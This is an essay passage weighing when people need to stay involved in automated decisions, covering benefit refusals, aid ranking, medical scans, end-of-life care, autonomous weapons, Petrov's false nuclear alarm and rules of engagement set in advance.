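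Answerability doesn't require a person to make the first decision. Suppose 300 claimants in the test case contest a refusal, and a caseworker reviews only those cases. If she wrongly overrode the system at the same rate, she would add at most three errors instead of 98. The claimants would also bring evidence that the system never had, so she should be able to catch some of its mistakes. The assumption that review only adds errors is plausible when the caseworker and the system have the same information, but much less plausible when the claimant has provided new evidence.

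Huq doubts even this limited form of review, because whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the strength of their case, some undeserving people will win, and the agency would do better to fix the data. The first problem is serious, though an agency can reduce it with short forms and free advice. Fixing the data is a good idea too, but it will mostly help future claimants and will come too late for someone whose rent is due this week.

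### Mercy and refusal

An official shows mercy when she waives a penalty that the rules allow. Huq argues that the possibility of mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody is entitled to mercy. The discretion to waive a penalty also lets an official be kind to people she likes and strict with everyone else.

A better reason to keep people involved is that they can refuse an unjust order. In March 1968, as American soldiers were killing hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of survivors. He told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the group, and he got the villagers out. A ruler who wants to massacre civilians normally needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse, but with enough autonomous weapons he might need only a few.

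This argument holds even if the machine makes no mistakes. If a government orders the arrest of everyone from a persecuted minority, a system that finds 99% of them is worse than a police force that finds 60% and warns some of the others.

But most people obey. Most of the soldiers at My Lai either took part or did nothing to stop it. A Centrelink employee warned her department's leadership in 2017 that Robodebt was raising false debts, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. People also refuse orders that are just. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, although the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry.

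Engineers could also build a machine that refuses some orders. But the buyer can choose another model, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a military may treat a supplier's limits as a defect. A programmed limit is more reliable than a soldier's conscience, but a software update can remove the limit.

*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also weaken moral restraint in the people who use them. Dehumanisation, official authorisation and routine all make killing easier, and the paper contends that these weapons strengthen all three. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't necessarily help, because approving dozens of targets a day is also routine.

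### Soldiers, patients and the case for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known argument that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. As Asaro describes it, Arkin proposes translating those laws and the commander's orders into constraints on a weapon's software. An "ethical governor" would block any action that broke those constraints. A robot could also sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to, so it wouldn't have to shoot first at someone who might be harmless.

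Much of the support for this argument comes from how people behave in war. Soldiers may take revenge for a friend's death or lie to protect a comrade, which a robot wouldn't do. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

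Asaro replies that applying the laws of war, unlike applying the rules of chess, takes judgment. To decide whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, for instance, a soldier has to judge the likely harm, how directly the civilian's act would cause it, and whether the act is meant to help one side. Such judgments may be very hard to program, but this argument depends on what machines can do, so it might not hold for better machines.

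Even if Arkin is right about accuracy, a lower error rate per strike doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If an army makes 1,000 strikes and 5% hit the wrong people, it makes 50 mistakes. If automation cuts the rate to 2% but makes strikes so cheap that the army makes 5,000, it makes 100 mistakes. Huq, despite his general scepticism, accepts that one might keep a person in the loop to prevent rapid growth in the use of lethal drones. A cap on the number of strikes would do this more directly, but an army at war is unlikely to adopt one.

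Slower or less accurate human decisions also harm patients and benefit claimants. A patient gains nothing from human involvement if a doctor wrongly dismisses a cancer that the AI found. Being human doesn't improve the judgment of a tired or prejudiced doctor. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's view that people should have a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

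Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue against assuming that machines will improve on bad human decisions, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Their argument is a good warning against comparing real people with an ideal machine, but it is weaker for reading a scan, where the patient mainly wants to know whether she has cancer.

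### Granting a benefit and refusing one

The arguments about dignity and answerability add to the practical case for automating approvals but not refusals, because only people who are refused money need reasons and a chance to contest them.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) bases a rule for humanitarian aid on this asymmetry. The software "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone by itself. Nowak trained the model only on a synthetic population. Its household scores agreed fairly well with food-consumption scores in three of four real surveys, but Nowak concedes the agreement is "partly built in" because the food-consumption score is one of the inputs. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the software would choose among real families competing for aid.

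The rule also has a gap. If the aid runs out after 500 households, the software's ranking has in effect refused the 501st, although nobody decided to refuse it. Nowak describes a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to rank households and find the poorest 29%. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. The geographic methods available to the government would have missed 55% to 67%, so dropping the software could have left out even more poor people. Where money is limited, a person should at least review a sample of those just below the cut-off and hear from anyone who thinks the ranking is wrong.

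A wrong payment from a limited budget may also leave someone else without money they need. Wrongly releasing a dangerous prisoner is worse. The asymmetry between helping and harming holds for the person whose case is being decided, and an agency has to check separately who else a mistake would harm.

### Reading a scan and choosing end-of-life care

Whether a scan shows a bleed is a factual question that later tests can often settle. If an AI working alone proved more accurate across the full range of patients, a hospital would have little reason to require a radiologist's signature, provided that someone could explain the result and respond if the patient's symptoms didn't fit it.

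A dying patient should decide whether to stay on a ventilator, with a doctor who can explain the AI's prediction and listen to her. The AI may estimate her chance of leaving hospital better than any doctor can. But if that chance is 5%, one patient would want to take it and another would want to go home. Neither would be making an error, so "more accurate" has no clear meaning beyond the estimate itself.

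If a patient is unconscious, accuracy matters because there may be a correct answer about what the patient would have wanted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled studies of relatives and other representatives and found that they predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly only 68% of the time. Some ethicists have proposed statistical models to predict these preferences more accurately. A good model would be worth consulting, but many patients choose a representative because they trust that person, and may prefer that person's decision even if the representative sometimes guesses wrong. A hospital could ask patients in advance whether they would rather rely on a relative or a model.

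### Intercepting a missile and attacking a person

Destroying an incoming missile doesn't usually violate anyone's dignity, and a crew that waits may die. Asaro accepts that a treaty banning autonomous weapons might exempt missile defences. The safety of that exemption depends on how accurately the defences identify missiles. In Iraq, Patriot systems misclassified planes as missiles and killed the aircrew.

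Unlike a missile, a soldier can also drop his rifle in surrender or collapse from a wound, and from that moment the law protects him. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that autonomous weapons can't recognise surrender or "the value of hesitation". Future weapons may be able to recognise surrender, but hesitation is harder to program because it is most useful when a soldier can't yet say what is wrong.

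Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, similarly distinguishes between the open sky and a city street. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that telling which requires an understanding of intent and context that a machine's pattern-matching lacks. His own experience complicates the argument. As a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the information might have helped, but he still wants a person to decide.

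Ramos's argument about accuracy no longer applies in the test case, where the machine is better at telling the child from the bomber. The strongest reason to keep people in charge of attacks on people is that a soldier might one day refuse a criminal order, and that reason still applies. It justifies some loss of accuracy, though probably not an unlimited one. If human approval doubled civilian deaths year after year, it would be hard to defend for this reason alone.

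### Petrov and nuclear launch

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

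People often cite Petrov's case to argue for keeping a human in the loop, but the outcome depended partly on luck. He later said his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and another officer on that shift might have reported an attack. A programmer could also have written Petrov's reasoning into the software as a rule to distrust warnings of small attacks.

Base rates are the better argument for having a person decide how to respond to a nuclear alarm. Suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the true ones because no country has attacked another with nuclear missiles. So we can't test whether an AI would decide more accurately than people, and a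 mistake could kill millions.

In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States should consider an automated nuclear response because faster missiles leave leaders too little time to decide. But a country with nuclear submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so it loses less by waiting than by launching in error.

In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The statement covers only the final decision to launch. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives more detail about the false intelligence that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, which an analyst had produced with the help of AI. American forces were preparing to board the ship, and military planes were already in the air, when someone discovered the error.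 One of CNN's sources said the incident "almost started a war". People made the decisions throughout, so the 2024 statement wouldn't have prevented it. For a person to catch a false alarm, as Petrov did, leaders also have to give them information that doesn't come from the same system.

### Setting the rules beforehand

If people are unreliable at the last moment, they could exercise their judgement earlier. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see one have to judge from its movements, the time of day and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are consistent enough to guide a soldier, a model can use them too. A frightened soldier with seconds to decide may not do any better than the model in a situation that is too new for it.

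Either way, someone has to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing an innocent driver. Let *p* be the chance that the van is a threat, *M* the harm of letting a threat go and *K* the harm of hitting an innocent van. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire only when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or *p* > *K*/(*K* + *M*).

If *K* is nine times *M*, the van has to be more than 90% likely to be a threat. If the two are equal, 50% is enough. Santoro wants senior leaders to set this balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, rather than leaving it to each crew. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual targets.

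This is a strong proposal for choosing *K* and *M*. Those choices are moral judgements, which people should make openly and with time to argue. The proposal also suits a benefits agency, where elected politicians could decide how many honest claimants the agency may investigate to catch one fraud. Huq similarly points out that people already exercise judgement when they design a model.

It does much less for the individual. Out of 100 vans that are each 90% likely to be a threat, about ten are harmless. The leaders who set the threshold accepted that number without knowing anything about the ten drivers. One van may have a child's bicycle tied to the roof, which a soldier might notice even though no rule covers it. Santoro argues against overrides by an operator who has no more information than the system, so the argument doesn't rule out stopping a strike because of something the system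 can't detect. The law of war also requires precautions in each attack, however accurate the system is on average.

Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has "failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and proposes human involvement before, after and above the loop instead. For a benefit claim, people could set the rules beforehand and hear the claimant afterwards, and she might lose little if a machine made the decision itself. A hearing afterwards can't help the driver of the white van if soldiers have killed him, so a person has to look at his van before they fire.
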